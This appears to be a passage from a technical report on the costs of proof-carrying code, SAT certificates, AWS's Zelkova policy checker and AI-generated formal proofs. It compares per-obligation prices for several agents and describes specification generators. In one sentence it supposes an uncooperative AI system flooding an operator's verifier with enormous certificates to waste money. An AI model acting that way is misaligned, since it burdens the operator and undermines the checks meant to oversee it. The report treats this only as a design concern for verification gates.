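The checker runs at each compilation without proof search, so its cost follows the formula for a gate, G/N + c. As with a gate, engineers can replace the allocator without a new proof. Leroy and a colleague later proved two validators for instruction scheduling, in which the compiler reorders instructions so the processor spends less time waiting.

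The theorem doesn't guarantee that the checker will accept a correct translation. When a validator rejects an optimisation, the compiler can keep the slower code from before that step, but an AI system asked for something new often has no earlier version to return to.

### Code that arrives with a proof

In the late 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code for programs from suppliers the user does not trust. The user's computer publishes a safety policy, and the supplier must attach a proof that the program obeys it.

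Suppose an operating system lets outsiders install small programs that inspect network packets, on condition that they never read beyond the end of a packet. The system scans a submitted program and generates one condition for each read, for example that position i is less than the packet's length n. The supplier's proof might show that the program tests i against n just before the read and stops if i is too large. The system checks the proof and then runs the program at full speed, without adding its own test at each read. If somebody tampers with the program on the way, the system generates its conditions from the altered code, and it rejects the program unless the old proof still satisfies them, in which case the altered program is still safe.

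With proof-carrying code, the supplier pays for the search (a·s in the formula for the cost per output) and each user pays only for a check. If the operator of an AI system also runs the gatekeeper, it may be both supplier and user. Proof-carrying code then moves a cost from one part of the operator's budget to another.

For simple properties, proof-carrying code soon overcame Pnueli and colleagues' objection that people had to produce the central part of each proof by hand. Necula describes Touchstone, a compiler for a restricted version of C that automatically proves the type safety of its output, which means, roughly, that the output never treats a piece of data as something it is not. The checks also exposed many bugs in Touchstone, some in code that its developers had reused from mature compilers.

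A good certificate can reduce the checker's work to simple arithmetic. *CrossCheck I* (Dall'Olio, 2026) uses certificates to prove upper limits on the number of steps a program takes. The certificates include numbers called Farkas multipliers, which show that one inequality follows from others. Suppose a checker knows that x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 4, and must confirm that 2x + y ≤ 10. The certificate supplies the multipliers 2 and 1, and the checker calculates that 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Finding suitable multipliers for a program with many variables requires an algorithm, but confirming them takes only multiplication and addition. Dall'Olio proved in Lean that the checker is sound no matter who produced the certificate, but the paper contains no timings.

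### Proofs attached to AI answers

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends proof-carrying code to AI answers and calls the result proof-carrying output. An authority such as a tax office publishes a rule φ, which takes signed inputs x and an AI system's answer y and returns 1 if they comply. The AI system returns y with a machine-checkable proof that φ(x, y) = 1. Before acting on the answer, the user has independent programs check the proof. The user then records a cryptographic commitment on a ledger that nobody can alter. The commitment fixes the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the time and the version of the checking program without revealing them, and the user discloses the proof only in an audit.

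Each answer therefore requires a proof, at least one check and a ledger entry. To make the proofs more reliable, Avni and colleagues suggest that regulators publish small language models trained on worked examples for each rule. A regulator would pay for each model once, and it could make every later search under that rule cheaper.

Working versions have been built for tax calculations, self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations. The rules have to be ones that a computer can always decide, so a proof may not save any work. If the tax is 10% on the first $20,000 of income and 20% on the rest, the tax on $80,000 is $14,000, and an auditor's computer can recalculate that about as fast as it could check a proof. The ledger would then be more useful than the proof. A proof would save work if the rule required that no permitted combination of deductions gives a lower tax. With 30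 optional deductions there are more than a billion combinations, and a short argument might rule out most of them at once.

Avni and colleagues exclude free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the rule from their proposal. The proof that $14,000 is the right tax on $80,000 is still valid even if the taxpayer in the example really earned $100,000.

### A certificate of 200 terabytes

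A SAT solver determines whether a logical formula can be true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "a or b" and "a or not b", and the solver looks for values of the variables that make every clause true. If it finds them, those values are the certificate, which anyone can check quickly. If none exist, the solver can write out the clauses it derived on the way to a contradiction.

The four clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or c" and "not a or not c" have no solution, and the first line of the certificate is the new clause "a". To check that line, the checker sets a to false. The first clause then requires b and the second requires not b, which is impossible, so a must be true. The other two clauses now require both c and not c, which is also impossible, so the checker has confirmed the result in two steps.

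Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, used this method to answer the old question of whether the whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The split is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. A computer can check that the split is possible in a second by going through one successful example, but the certificate of impossibility was almost 200 terabytes long.

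Solving the problem took about 35,000 hours of processor time, and checking the proof took about 16,000. The problem was split into a million parts. On average, the computer spent 79 seconds dividing each part further, 48 seconds solving it and 61 seconds checking the proof. Checking therefore took longer than the solving step, and took less time overall only because the 35,000 hours include the time spent dividing.

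Even compressed, the proofs took up 14 terabytes, too much to share conveniently. Heule and colleagues instead published a 68-gigabyte file from which others can regenerate the proofs in about 13,000 hours. Regenerating and checking them all takes about 29,000 hours, 83% of the time it took to solve the problem.

The first team's checking program had not been proved correct, so a second team repeated the check with one that they had proved correct in Coq. They first converted the proofs to a format in which each step lists the earlier clauses it relies on, so that the checker doesn't have to search for them. The conversion took 871 days of processor time and increased the total size to 389 terabytes. The proved checker then took 2,608 days, about 62,600 hours. Including the time to regenerate the proofs, the second check took about 95,700 hours, or 2.7 times as long as solving the problem,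 although the two teams used different computers.

Part of the checking time came from using proved code. In a trial on 280 smaller problems, the proved checker ran out of time on 20. The team then replaced its proved method of storing sets with the programming language's built-in one, which nobody had proved correct, and the checker finished every problem. A user can therefore get faster checks by trusting more code without proof.

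Even a proved checker confirms only that the formula has no solution, so someone still has to check that the formula states the mathematical question correctly. Heule and colleagues generated their formula with a 19-line program, short enough to check by reading. The later project's web page, *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, also includes a formal treatment of this step.

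*Verified Substitution Redundancy Checking* (2024) reports that the standard certificate formats have since gained efficient, formally verified checkers. The paper adds a checker for a more powerful format, which allows short proofs of three problems that probably have no comparably short proofs in the standard formats. At an illustrative 5 cents per processor-hour, the 95,700 hours would cost about $4,800, far too much for a script that runs once.

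### A billion solver calls a day

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a system called Zelkova to check its customers' access policies. A policy is a list of statements that allow or deny requests. Zelkova translates the policy and a question about it, such as "does this policy allow public access?", into a logical formula. It then runs several SMT solvers on the formula at once and uses the first answer. SMT solvers extend SAT solving to text, numbers and other kinds of data.

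Zelkova has to check all of a policy's statements together, for every possible request, because one statement can deny a request that another allows. Suppose a policy allows requests from networks A and B, allows requests from organisation 2, and denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. On its own, the second statement would allow a request from organisation 2 on network B, but the third denies it.

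The policy comes with no evidence, so Zelkova searches for an answer each time. Because policies can contain wildcards, which stand for any text, no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. Zelkova usually takes between a couple of hundred milliseconds and tens of seconds. At 5 cents per processor-hour, a billion calls would cost about $2,800 if each took 0.2 seconds and about $417,000 if each took 30 seconds.

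Solver calls for access policies grew from a thousand a day to a billion a day within five years, by 2022. Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* puts the total for all of AWS at more than a billion a day. The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that a single solver, cvc5, now handles about a billion a day across several AWS products. These counts cover different things, so they don't show whether use of Zelkova has grown since 2022. The number of policies checked must be lower than the number of calls, since one question can go to several solvers.

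Speed matters because Zelkova stops a solver after 30 seconds, and if no solver has answered by then, AWS cautiously assumes that the policy allows public access. A security feature may then block access to the customer's data, even though the customer has changed nothing. If the data belonged to a smart lock, somebody could be unable to get into their home. When AWS engineers tested a newer version of their solver, it timed out on some questions that the old one had answered. The developers fixed that, but the new version was still half as fast on many easy questions, and the engineers ended up running both versions.

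Zelkova answers narrow questions, and even those can be hard to state. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that treats a policy as public if it admits more than a certain number of internet addresses. Solvers are poor at counting, and a policy can allow a range of addresses while excluding part of it, so engineers had trouble expressing the test in a form that every solver in the group supports. A policy is also only one input to the final decision. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate tool that handles how different types of policy interact.

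### Which AI outputs could be checked this cheaply

Zelkova can already check an AI-written access policy, because it works from the policy's text, whoever wrote it. An agent that drafted 1,000 policies a day would add 1,000 questions for Zelkova to answer. Even if each question ran four solvers for 30 seconds, the total would be about $1.70 a day at the same price.

Translating a program from C to Rust comes next, because the old program defines what the new one must do, as source code does for a compiler. But gcc changes a program in at most 13 passes, each of a limited kind, and gives most instructions a serial number that stays the same between passes. Necula's validator used those numbers to match the versions before and after each pass. A language model that rewrites a whole program at once provides no intermediate versions or serial numbers for a validator to use.

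An operator could ask the model to supply one by listing, along with the Rust program, which loops in the two programs correspond and what equalities hold there, as in a simulation relation. This would probably be easier than modifying gcc, since it takes an instruction to the model instead of new compiler code. A mistake in the list would make the validator reject the translation, and the model would have to try again. The operator could also ask the model to make one small change at a time and validate each change.

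A proved checker such as the second team's cannot accept a false certificate, but an uncooperative AI system could still waste the operator's money by submitting enormous certificates. The operator would have to limit certificate size and checking time, and some valid proofs would exceed the limits.

Ordinary text is much harder to put into a form a solver can use. The University of Washington article lists an AWS feature that uses cvc5 to check natural-language content against an organisation's policies. Something must first translate the text into logic, and the solver cannot confirm that the translation is right. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days. A customer asks about returning a coat bought on 20 February, and a chatbot answers that this is possible "until the end of the month". If that means February, the answer complies with the policy. If the customer is asking in March,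 it means 31 March, which is 39 days after the purchase. A solver could check either version in a fraction of a second, but it cannot tell which month the chatbot meant.

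## How the cost of a machine-found proof grows

A solver can check a shop's returns rule or a cloud access policy in seconds. Proving a whole program correct takes much longer. Since 2025, several research groups have published the costs of their AI-generated proofs, which range from less than a cent for a contest theorem to an estimated $1,950 for a translator with more than 4,000 lines of specification. Program length explains only part of the difference.

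### The burden ratio and why it is hard to compute

The burden ratio, which is the cost of a program's proof divided by the cost of the program, determines how many outputs an operator's budget can cover. Suppose an AI system writes $1,000 worth of programs a day and the operator can spend another $1,000 on proofs. At a ratio of 2, the proofs cover half the programs. At 10 they cover a tenth, and at 100 they cover only one in a hundred, so the operator has to pick the programs where a mistake would do the most harm. A safety plan that requires a proof of every program may be sensible at a ratio of 2 but impossible at 100.

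The ratio of proof cost to programming cost is easier to measure with AI agents than with people, whose skill and persistence vary. A researcher can give one agent a specification and record what it spends until its program passes basic tests. A second agent running the same model then proves that the program meets the specification, and the researcher records what it spends, including on failed attempts. The ratio will differ from task to task, so the spread matters as much as the average.

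The published experiments mostly don't separate the cost of writing code from the cost of proving it. In *Djinnlang*, one agent writes the code and the proof together. The theorems in *VERITAS* have no program behind them. In *Function Contracts and Beyond*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents prove C libraries that people had already written, so the experiment doesn't include the cost of writing the code.

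One can still compare lengths. Li and colleagues needed 76 lines of Rocq per line of C, counting specifications and supporting code, while seL4 has 23 lines of proof per line of C and the Djinnlang compiler has 6.7 per line of code. But these figures are a poor substitute for a cost ratio, because an agent can write ten easy lines for less than one hard one.

### Two bills for the same three programs

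*Djinnlang* contains the most detailed price list. A specification in this language for finding the largest number in a list has two lines: the result is in the list, and no item in the list is greater than the result. An ordinary program, the translator, turns these lines into four obligations for the agent:

1. Prove that any two results that fit the specification are equal.
2. Prove that every non-empty list has a result that fits.
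3. Write the code.
4. Prove that the code's result fits.

The first proof is short. If r and s both fit, then r is in the list and so is no greater than s, and by the same argument s is no greater than r, so they are equal. Requiring that only one result fit is unusual, since most specifications allow several. Djinnlang's developers require this so that the agent cannot choose what the program computes.

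The table below breaks down the bills of Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, the two agents that wrote and proved the same three programs. It covers only the first version of each program that the Dafny verifier accepted, before any work on speed.

| Program | Lines of specification | Obligations | Fable 5.1 | Per obligation | GPT-6 Astra | Per obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
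| Sudoku solver | 70 | 61 | $51 | 84 cents | $4.31 | 7 cents |
| Data compressor | 81 | 63 | $236 | $3.75 | $8.87 | 14 cents |
| Interpreter for a small language | 166 | 132 | $73 | 55 cents | $3.02 | 2 cents |
| All three | 317 | 256 | $360 | $1.41 | $16.20 | 6 cents |

The interpreter has twice as many obligations as the compressor, but its proof cost about a third as much with either agent. Its specification consists of many small rules, such as what happens when a program adds two numbers. The compressor's specification requires the shortest possible encoding of the file, so the agent had to prove that none of a vast number of other encodings would be shorter. Most of Fable 5.1's work on the compressor went into this argument. The cost of a proof therefore depends a good deal on what the specification requires, which the number of obligations doesn't show.

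The two agents also wrote very different programs. For the compressor, Fable 5.1 wrote 448 lines of code and 2,339 lines of proof, while GPT-6 Astra wrote 72 lines of code and 206 lines of proof. Both agents met the same specification, which did not mention speed. After each had made one attempt to speed up its programs, Fable 5.1's solver finished a set of hard Sudoku puzzles in 0.13 seconds and GPT-6 Astra's took 47.8 seconds. On a 4-megabyte text, Fable 5.1's compressor took 0.63 seconds and GPT-6 Astra's took 25.6 seconds. A fast algorithm usually takes shortcuts, and each shortcut needs an argument that it doesn't change the result, which probably accounts for part of Fable 5.1's longer proof.

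Part of the gap in price comes from the accounting. These are list prices, which nobody paid because the developers used flat subscriptions. Most of Fable 5.1's cost was for storing text for later reuse, a category the Codex logs do not record. GPT-6 Astra's stated total of $46.89, which includes the work on speed, is also higher than the $39.50 sum of its itemised costs. But Fable 5.1 wrote 16 times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra for the first versions, so most of the difference is probably real.

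A price based on output tokens can also be misleading. At $10 per million, the 954,000 tokens that Fable 5.1 wrote for the first versions would cost $9.54, less than 3% of the $360. Most of the rest paid for text that the agent stored and reread as it worked. Estimates that count only output tokens, such as the $18,000 for writing out the proofs from Anthropic and Theorem, could be far too low for the same reason.

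The translator is also a Djinnlang program, but a much larger one. Its 4,088 lines of specification produced 2,106 obligations, and GPT-6 Astra proved them all in one run over several days, using 1.4 billion tokens at an estimated cost of $1,950. That is 93 cents per obligation, about 15 times what the same model spent per obligation on the small programs. The proofs were longer, at 15 lines per obligation instead of 4, and each line cost more than three times as much. In an earlier stage, while the developers were still drafting the specification, four obligations turned out to be impossible to prove, each because of a mistake in the draft.

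### What other groups counted

*Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for verifying the server side of web applications, such as a taxi-booking service. The system translates each API, a function that other programs can call, from Scala code into Lean. It then generates theorems about what the API should do and tries to prove them. If it can't prove one, it tries to prove the opposite, which would confirm a bug.

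Xu and colleagues report an average cost of $2.19 per API, measured on the taxi service. This is the cost of trying to verify an API, whether or not the attempt succeeded, and the system proved only 51% of the theorems about the service's APIs. They also give a model cost of 34 cents without saying what it covers. It is probably the cost per theorem attempted, because the service had 165 theorems and 25 APIs, and 165 × $0.34 / 25 is $2.24, close to the reported $2.19. If so, the system spent about 65 cents for each of the 86 theorems it proved, including the cost of failed attempts.

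Ryan, Erfan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?*, gave six freely downloadable models one attempt at each of 100 theorems from real Coq projects. They divided each model's total usage by the number of proofs that Coq accepted, so the average includes usage from failed attempts.

| Source | Task | Model | Cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
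| *VERITAS* (2026) | Contest theorem in Lean | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.6 cents per theorem | All 244 theorems, proved or not |
| *VERITAS* (2026) | The same | GPT-6 Luna | 0.9 cents per theorem | The same |
| Xu and colleagues (2025) | API of a web service | DeepSeek-R1 | $2.19 per API | All attempts, about half of them successful |
| *Djinnlang* (2026) | Small program with its proof | GPT-6 Astra | $5.40 per program | Code and proof, all obligations met |
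| *Djinnlang* (2026) | The same | Claude Fable 5.1 | $120 per program | The same |
| *Djinnlang* (2026) | Translator with its proof | GPT-6 Astra | $1,950 | The same |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | Function in a C library | Mostly GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash | 1 billion tokens per function | Contracts and proofs for 204 functions, including text the agents reread |
| Ryan and colleagues (2026) | Theorem from a Coq project | Llama 3.3 | 741 output tokens per proof | All 100 attempts, eight of them successful |

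Li and colleagues measured tokens, not dollars. Tokens for Djinnlang's translator averaged $1.39 per million, and at that price a billion tokens would cost about $1,400. A small model such as GLM-5.3-Flash would normally be much cheaper, so the real cost per function may have been well below that.

The contest theorems are cheap to prove partly because the proofs can use Mathlib, a shared Lean library of more than 176,000 theorems and lemmas that other people have already proved. An agent proving something about a customer's invoices has no comparable library about invoices unless someone builds one.

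### Why the last proofs cost the most

The cost per proof rises steeply within one set of problems, which an average price doesn't show. *VERITAS* first asks the model for five complete proofs of each theorem, then searches for proofs of those that remain. Claude Haiku 5.5 proved 175 theorems in the first stage at 0.4 cents each. One round of searching added 29 more at 0.8 cents each, and further rounds added another 8 at 6.6 cents each. The other 32 stayed unproved. An operator who needed only most of the proofs could have stopped after the first stage and avoided paying about 17 times as much for each of the last 8.

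Much of this system's saving comes from giving up early on theorems it is unlikely to prove. After the first stage, the model estimates its chance of proving each remaining theorem, and those below 10% get two rounds of search instead of ten. This cut the cost of the search by 29% with one model, which proved one fewer theorem as a result, and by 21% with the other, which proved five fewer. A gate for AI outputs could do the same, but the customer wouldn't get any output it gave up on.

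The length of a proof rose roughly with the square of the length of its statement in the human-written proofs studied in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015). The proofs came from seL4 and the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle work. At that rate, if a 10-line statement takes 20 lines of proof, a 100-line one would take about 2,000. Splitting the long statement into ten short ones would reduce the total to 200 lines, but only if the parts can be proved separately, and in a program they often depend on each other.

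The cost of machine-found proofs might grow in the same way. The three small Djinnlang programs averaged 85 obligations and $5.40 with GPT-6 Astra. The translator had 25 times as many obligations, so it would have cost $133 if the cost grew in proportion to obligations and about $3,300 if it grew with their square. It cost $1,950, which is between the two but closer to the square. This is weak evidence because it compares only two sizes, and obligations are not the same as statement length.

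**Stronger properties.** Li and colleagues had their agents verify two versions of a red-black tree, which stores items in sorted order and keeps itself balanced so that searches stay fast. For one version, the agents proved little more than memory safety, meaning that the code never touches memory it shouldn't, and used 0.6 billion tokens per function. For the other, they also proved that each operation does the right thing, for example that inserting an item adds it and keeps the tree sorted and balanced. This took 7 billion tokens per function. The two versions had different code and the agents ran on different models, but the difference in tokens is large enough that the stronger property probably accounts for much of it.

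In every library for which Li and colleagues have detailed records, three functions used at least two thirds of the tokens spent on proving functions. At that share, in a library of 25 functions, each of the three would use about 15 times as many tokens as an average one of the others. Size is part of the reason. The proof of one function, which does the main mixing step in SHA-256, was so long that Rocq's final check exceeded the time limit after the agent had completed every step. Each revision of a long proof also repeats slow checks, and calls to Rocq took up most of the time that the agents spent using tools.

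In the same SHA-256 library, token use grew much faster than the number of functions proved. A general coding agent running GLM-5.3-Flash proved 11 of the 25 functions with 0.24 billion tokens and stopped. An agent instructed to continue until it had finished proved 19 with 1.9 billion. The full system, which manages many agents and revises their specifications, proved all 25 with 15 billion, about eight times as many tokens for six more functions. This comparison overstates the tokens needed for those six, because the full system also proved that the functions work together and the simpler agents left defects in their specifications. But multiplying the first agent's tokens per function by 25 would have given an estimate of 0.55 billion, less than a twenty-fifth of what the full system used.

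**Changes to the specification along the way.** Li and colleagues give an example in which a C function counts the items in a list:

1. The obvious contract says that the function returns the number of items.
2. The proof fails at the step that adds one to the counter, because a list of more than 2,147,483,647 items would exceed the largest number the counter can hold.
3. The agent adds a condition that the list must not be longer than that. The proof now succeeds.
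4. Every caller must show that its list is short enough. The function that adds an item had promised only to return "some list", which tells the caller nothing about its length.
5. The agent strengthens that promise to "the old list with the new item in front" and proves the function again.

A one-line correction has led to a new contract and a new proof for a function that was already proved. In a library with dozens of functions, the system pauses the affected proofs while it rebuilds everything they depend on.

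A proof costs more to find when the agent has to read more surrounding code. Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025) collected 849 proof tasks in *VeruSAGE* from eight real systems written in Rust, including operating systems and storage software. An average task has 947 lines, about 30 times as many as in an earlier benchmark of small exercises, but its proof is only five times as long. The agent therefore reads much more for each line it writes. At 10 tokens per line, an agent that rereads the whole task on each of 50 turns reads about 470,000 tokens to write 50 lines of proof. For one of the systems, a controller for computer clusters, the average task has 4,016 lines, half of them specification.

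Better models do better on this. An earlier system that ran on GPT-4o and could look up example proofs from the same project solved 20% or less of the tasks in three comparable projects. Yang and colleagues' best combination solved more than 80%, taking 7.2 minutes per task on average. The success rate was 83% on the 157 tasks from an operating system that its developers had not yet published, so the models could not have memorised those answers.

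The six models that Ryan and colleagues tested made 600 attempts and produced 21 valid proofs. Together they wrote about 928,000 tokens, or about 44,000 for each valid proof. No model proved any of the 23 theorems whose human proofs were longer than 10 lines. Many failures had little to do with logic. One model ran out of space on 98 of its 100 answers, and another made syntax errors in 93.

Llama 3.3 used 741 output tokens per valid proof and Gemma 4 used 4,350, but Llama proved only 8 theorems and Gemma proved 12. Llama's answers averaged 59 tokens, so its failed attempts used few tokens. An operator who must reject every unproved output would probably prefer Gemma, since a rejected output usually costs more than a few thousand tokens.

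These models had one attempt each and no chance to correct mistakes. *VERITAS* kept the part of each rejected proof that Lean had accepted and tried standard automatic methods on the step that failed. With GPT-6 Luna, this completed 17 proofs without another call to the model.

### What carries over when an output changes

If an AI system produces a new version of a program, some of the old proof may still apply. In *Djinnlang*, the proofs that a specification has exactly one acceptable result don't refer to the code, so an agent that replaces a slow method of finding the largest number with a fast one keeps those proofs and only has to prove that the new code's result meets the specification.

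The cost of making the programs faster gives an idea of what that last part can cost. The specifications stayed the same, and the developers accepted a change only if the proofs still passed and the program ran faster.

| Program | Fable 5.1: first version | Fable 5.1: faster version | GPT-6 Astra: first version | GPT-6 Astra: faster version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | $51 | $36 | $4.31 | $5.74 |
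| Data compressor | $236 | $84 | $8.87 | $10.19 |
| Interpreter | $73 | $546 | $3.02 | $7.37 |

With Fable 5.1, improving the compressor cost much less than writing it, probably because the hard argument about the shortest encoding already existed. Improving the interpreter cost more than seven times as much as writing the first version. The agent replaced it with a much more elaborate design, and the proof grew from 655 lines to 2,564. These costs include the search for a faster design, so they overstate the cost of the proofs alone. Still, in four of the six cases the change cost more than the original, which is evidence against expecting a second version to be nearly free.

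When the specification changes, the agent should be able to keep the proofs of functions the change doesn't affect, because Djinnlang's checker compares each obligation with a newly generated one and accepts the old proof if the statements are identical. Its developers also suggest storing proofs and sharing them between runs, but have not built this. For now, someone who deleted the translator's code and regenerated it from the specification could expect to pay around $1,950 again.

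AI outputs are more often new programs that merely resemble old ones, and there is little evidence about this case. The system built by Xu and colleagues gives the model earlier successful proofs as examples, preferring those about the same API, then the same service, then the whole project, so later theorems have more examples to draw on. But the system proved 52% of the theorems for its largest project, with 25 APIs, and 50% for its smallest, with two. The examples may have helped with harder theorems in the larger project, or they may have made little difference. The method that produced the poor results with GPT-4o on Rust systems also supplied examples from the same project.

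In the formula for the cost per output, similarity between outputs could lower a, the number of attempts, or s, the cost of each attempt. If the first invoice program cost $5.40 to prove and each later one cost half as much, proving a thousand would cost about $2,700. The cost would still recur with each new program, and the operator would do better to prove one general invoice program if it could handle the differences among the thousand.

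### What the same money buys in testing

If a processor-hour costs 5 cents, the $236 that Fable 5.1 spent on the compressor would buy 4,720 hours of testing. If compressing and restoring a small file takes a thousandth of a second, that is enough time to test 17 billion files. A compressor that passed all these tests would be very unlikely to corrupt an ordinary small file. Testing would be much worse at showing that each encoding is the shortest possible, because it would require trying every alternative, which is practical only for very short files.

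Testing can also find faults that the specification doesn't cover. GPT-6 Astra's first compressor met all its proof obligations, but it crashed after about a tenth of a second on each of the three large files the developers tried, the smallest of which was one megabyte. It had run out of stack, the memory a program uses to track unfinished function calls, and the specification did not address stack use.

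Xu and colleagues compare their cost of $2.19 per API with the average pay of American test engineers, which they give as $52 an hour. At that rate, $2.19 buys about two and a half minutes of an engineer's time. However, a person still has to examine every theorem that the system can neither prove nor refute. In the taxi service, 79 of the 165 theorems remained unproved. If an engineer took 10 minutes over each theorem, checking all 165 by hand would cost $1,430, and using the system first would cost about $740, including $55 for the model. An AI agent that wrote ordinary tests would cost less than the engineer, but Xu and colleagues did not try one.

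They also planted 11 bugs in their four projects, and the system detected 8. It missed one in a banking service that recorded withdrawals as positive amounts instead of negative ones, so a tester who deposited $100 and withdrew $10 would see a balance of $110 instead of $90. It caught one in a login function that failed to report an error when two accounts had the same phone number, a situation that a tester could easily forget to set up.

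Li and colleagues found a similar fault in a library for digital signatures. A program could supply an empty buffer of random bytes before choosing an algorithm, and the library accepted it because the required length was still zero. Choosing the algorithm then raised the required length to 16, and the library read 16 bytes from the empty buffer. The agents had written a contract that forbade calling the functions in this order, and a reviewer found the bug after asking why.

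## Who states what must be proved for each output

Most cost figures for machine-found proofs leave out σ, the cost of stating what an output must satisfy, because somebody had already written the theorem or the specification. The seL4 team wrote one specification for their kernel and revised it over several years. Changing it for the confidentiality proof, including repairs to older proofs, cost about $214,000 at the team's rate of pay, or 21 cents per device if a million devices run the kernel. An AI system that writes an invoice program and a dosage calculator needs two specifications, and each may be used for only one program.

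How often somebody has to write a specification depends on the kind of requirement.

| Kind of requirement | Example | Who states it | When the work recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The program never reads outside its memory | The developers of the verification tool | Hardly ever |
| Derived | The Rust program behaves like the C program it replaces | A program that reads the old code | With each new type of task |
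| Specific to the task | The morphine dose is right for the patient | Somebody who knows what the program is for | With each new task |

### Requirements that fit every program

Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects most memory errors before a program runs. The compiler can't check everything, and Rust's standard library has about 7,500 functions marked "unsafe", in which programmers must make sure themselves that certain operations are safe. In November 2024, AWS and the Rust Foundation launched a contest to prove the library free of undefined behaviour. A program has undefined behaviour if it performs an operation, such as reading past the end of an array, after which it may do anything.

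*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contestants began by writing proof harnesses by hand. A harness is a short piece of code that calls a function on symbolic inputs, which stand for every possible value at once. A tool called Kani then explores every path the function can take. In sixteen months the contestants wrote 725 Kani harnesses, 694 of them with a contract, which states what must be true before the function runs and what it guarantees afterwards. The growth in contracts levelled off around October 2025. Even at the average pace of those sixteen months, covering all 33,955 functions in the library would take more than 60 years, and a new version of the library comes out every six weeks.

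Kani's developers therefore built Autoharness, which writes the harnesses itself. Each harness calls a function with arbitrary inputs, and Kani checks for undefined behaviour. For a function that shifts the bits of a number, this covers every number and every shift distance. Kani verified 11,970 of the 16,748 harnesses Autoharness produced, covering about 35% of the library's functions. The rest failed because Kani ran out of time or could not handle some feature of the code. Running all 16,748 takes 69 minutes, according to *Kani* (2026), a paper on the tool.

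Nobody states what must be proved about the individual function, so σ is close to zero, and an operator could run the same tool on Rust code from an AI system. The guarantee is narrow, though, because a function that adds up an invoice wrongly will still pass if it has no undefined behaviour. Kani also doesn't check whether a function finishes, or whether two parts of a program change the same memory at once. Autoharness has to skip more than 9,600 functions that accept many types of input, according to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026).

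Even a generic requirement can depend on a statement about the inputs. Rust stores a length of time as seconds plus nanoseconds, and the nanoseconds must stay below one billion. Autoharness also tries values above that limit, such as two billion, so a function that relies on the limit may fail even though no well-behaved program would supply such a value. Someone has to write down such limits once for each type of data. Cook and colleagues consider a proof against a contract the strongest guarantee in the project, but only 989 functions, about 3% of the library, have such a proof.

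They also consider it a strong guarantee when an unsafe function passes without a contract, because the proof then covers every possible call. The Rust Foundation is more cautious and treats these results as useful for triage but not as complete safety proofs. That caution seems right, since Kani covers only some kinds of undefined behaviour. The contest has found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities. It has found a wrong result from one arithmetic operation and several documentation errors, and the Foundation attributes these findings to the precision that a formal specification demands. Automatic harnesses save the effort of writing specifications but probably lose some of this benefit.

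### Requirements derived from something that already exists

An operator who wants more than the absence of crashes can sometimes take the requirement from an existing program. Theorem's *lf-lean*, published in February 2026, is a translation of 1,276 statements from Rocq into Lean. They come from *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on reasoning about programs. Theorem's engineers did not write 1,276 specifications. They wrote one program, rocq-dove, that reads a Rocq statement and generates the theorem that any correct translation of it must satisfy. They call this a task-level specification generator. Each translation goes through five steps:

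1. Rocq-dove generates the theorem, which says that the translation is equivalent to the original.
2. An AI agent writes the Lean translation.
3. Another tool converts the Lean version back into Rocq, so that the theorem can compare two Rocq objects.
4. The agent proves the theorem.
5. A grader confirms that the proof is valid, that it proves the generated theorem and that it adds no unsupported assumptions.

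The difficult part was defining "equivalent". Two types of data are equivalent if values can be converted in both directions without losing anything. That definition is useless for logical statements because it makes all true statements equivalent, so the single word "true" would be a valid translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". The engineers therefore also required the parts of a translated statement to correspond to the parts of the original. If they had missed this problem, all the translated theorems could have been worthless, but they had to solve it only once for all 1,276 statements.

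Theorem claims that this method requires the same amount of human oversight however many tasks the agents take on, because people review only the generator. The agents translated and proved 1,237 of the statements without help. Six of the remaining 39 were very hard and held up the other 33. A person solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand.

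The claim holds for specifications but not quite for total human effort. All 15 hours went into the six hard statements, and a longer book would presumably contain more of them. The 15 hours also exclude the work of building rocq-dove. The agents produced about 7 million lines of Rocq proof and 1.5 million lines of Lean. The generator brings σ close to zero for each statement, but the search cost a·s recurs for each one.

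A generator like this works only for tasks that preserve behaviour, such as translating a program, speeding it up or reorganising its code. Theorem's engineers suggest that many new features are largely variations on old ones, so their specifications would be easy to derive, but lf-lean tests only translation. The old program may also contain errors. If it rounds a tax bill in the wrong direction, the new program must make the same mistake to be proved equivalent.

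### A correct proof about a library with a bug

Anthropic and Theorem derived the specifications for their proofs about 123 libraries from existing fuzz tests. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, object that a fuzz test usually calls a library in one fixed way, so the proof covers only that use.

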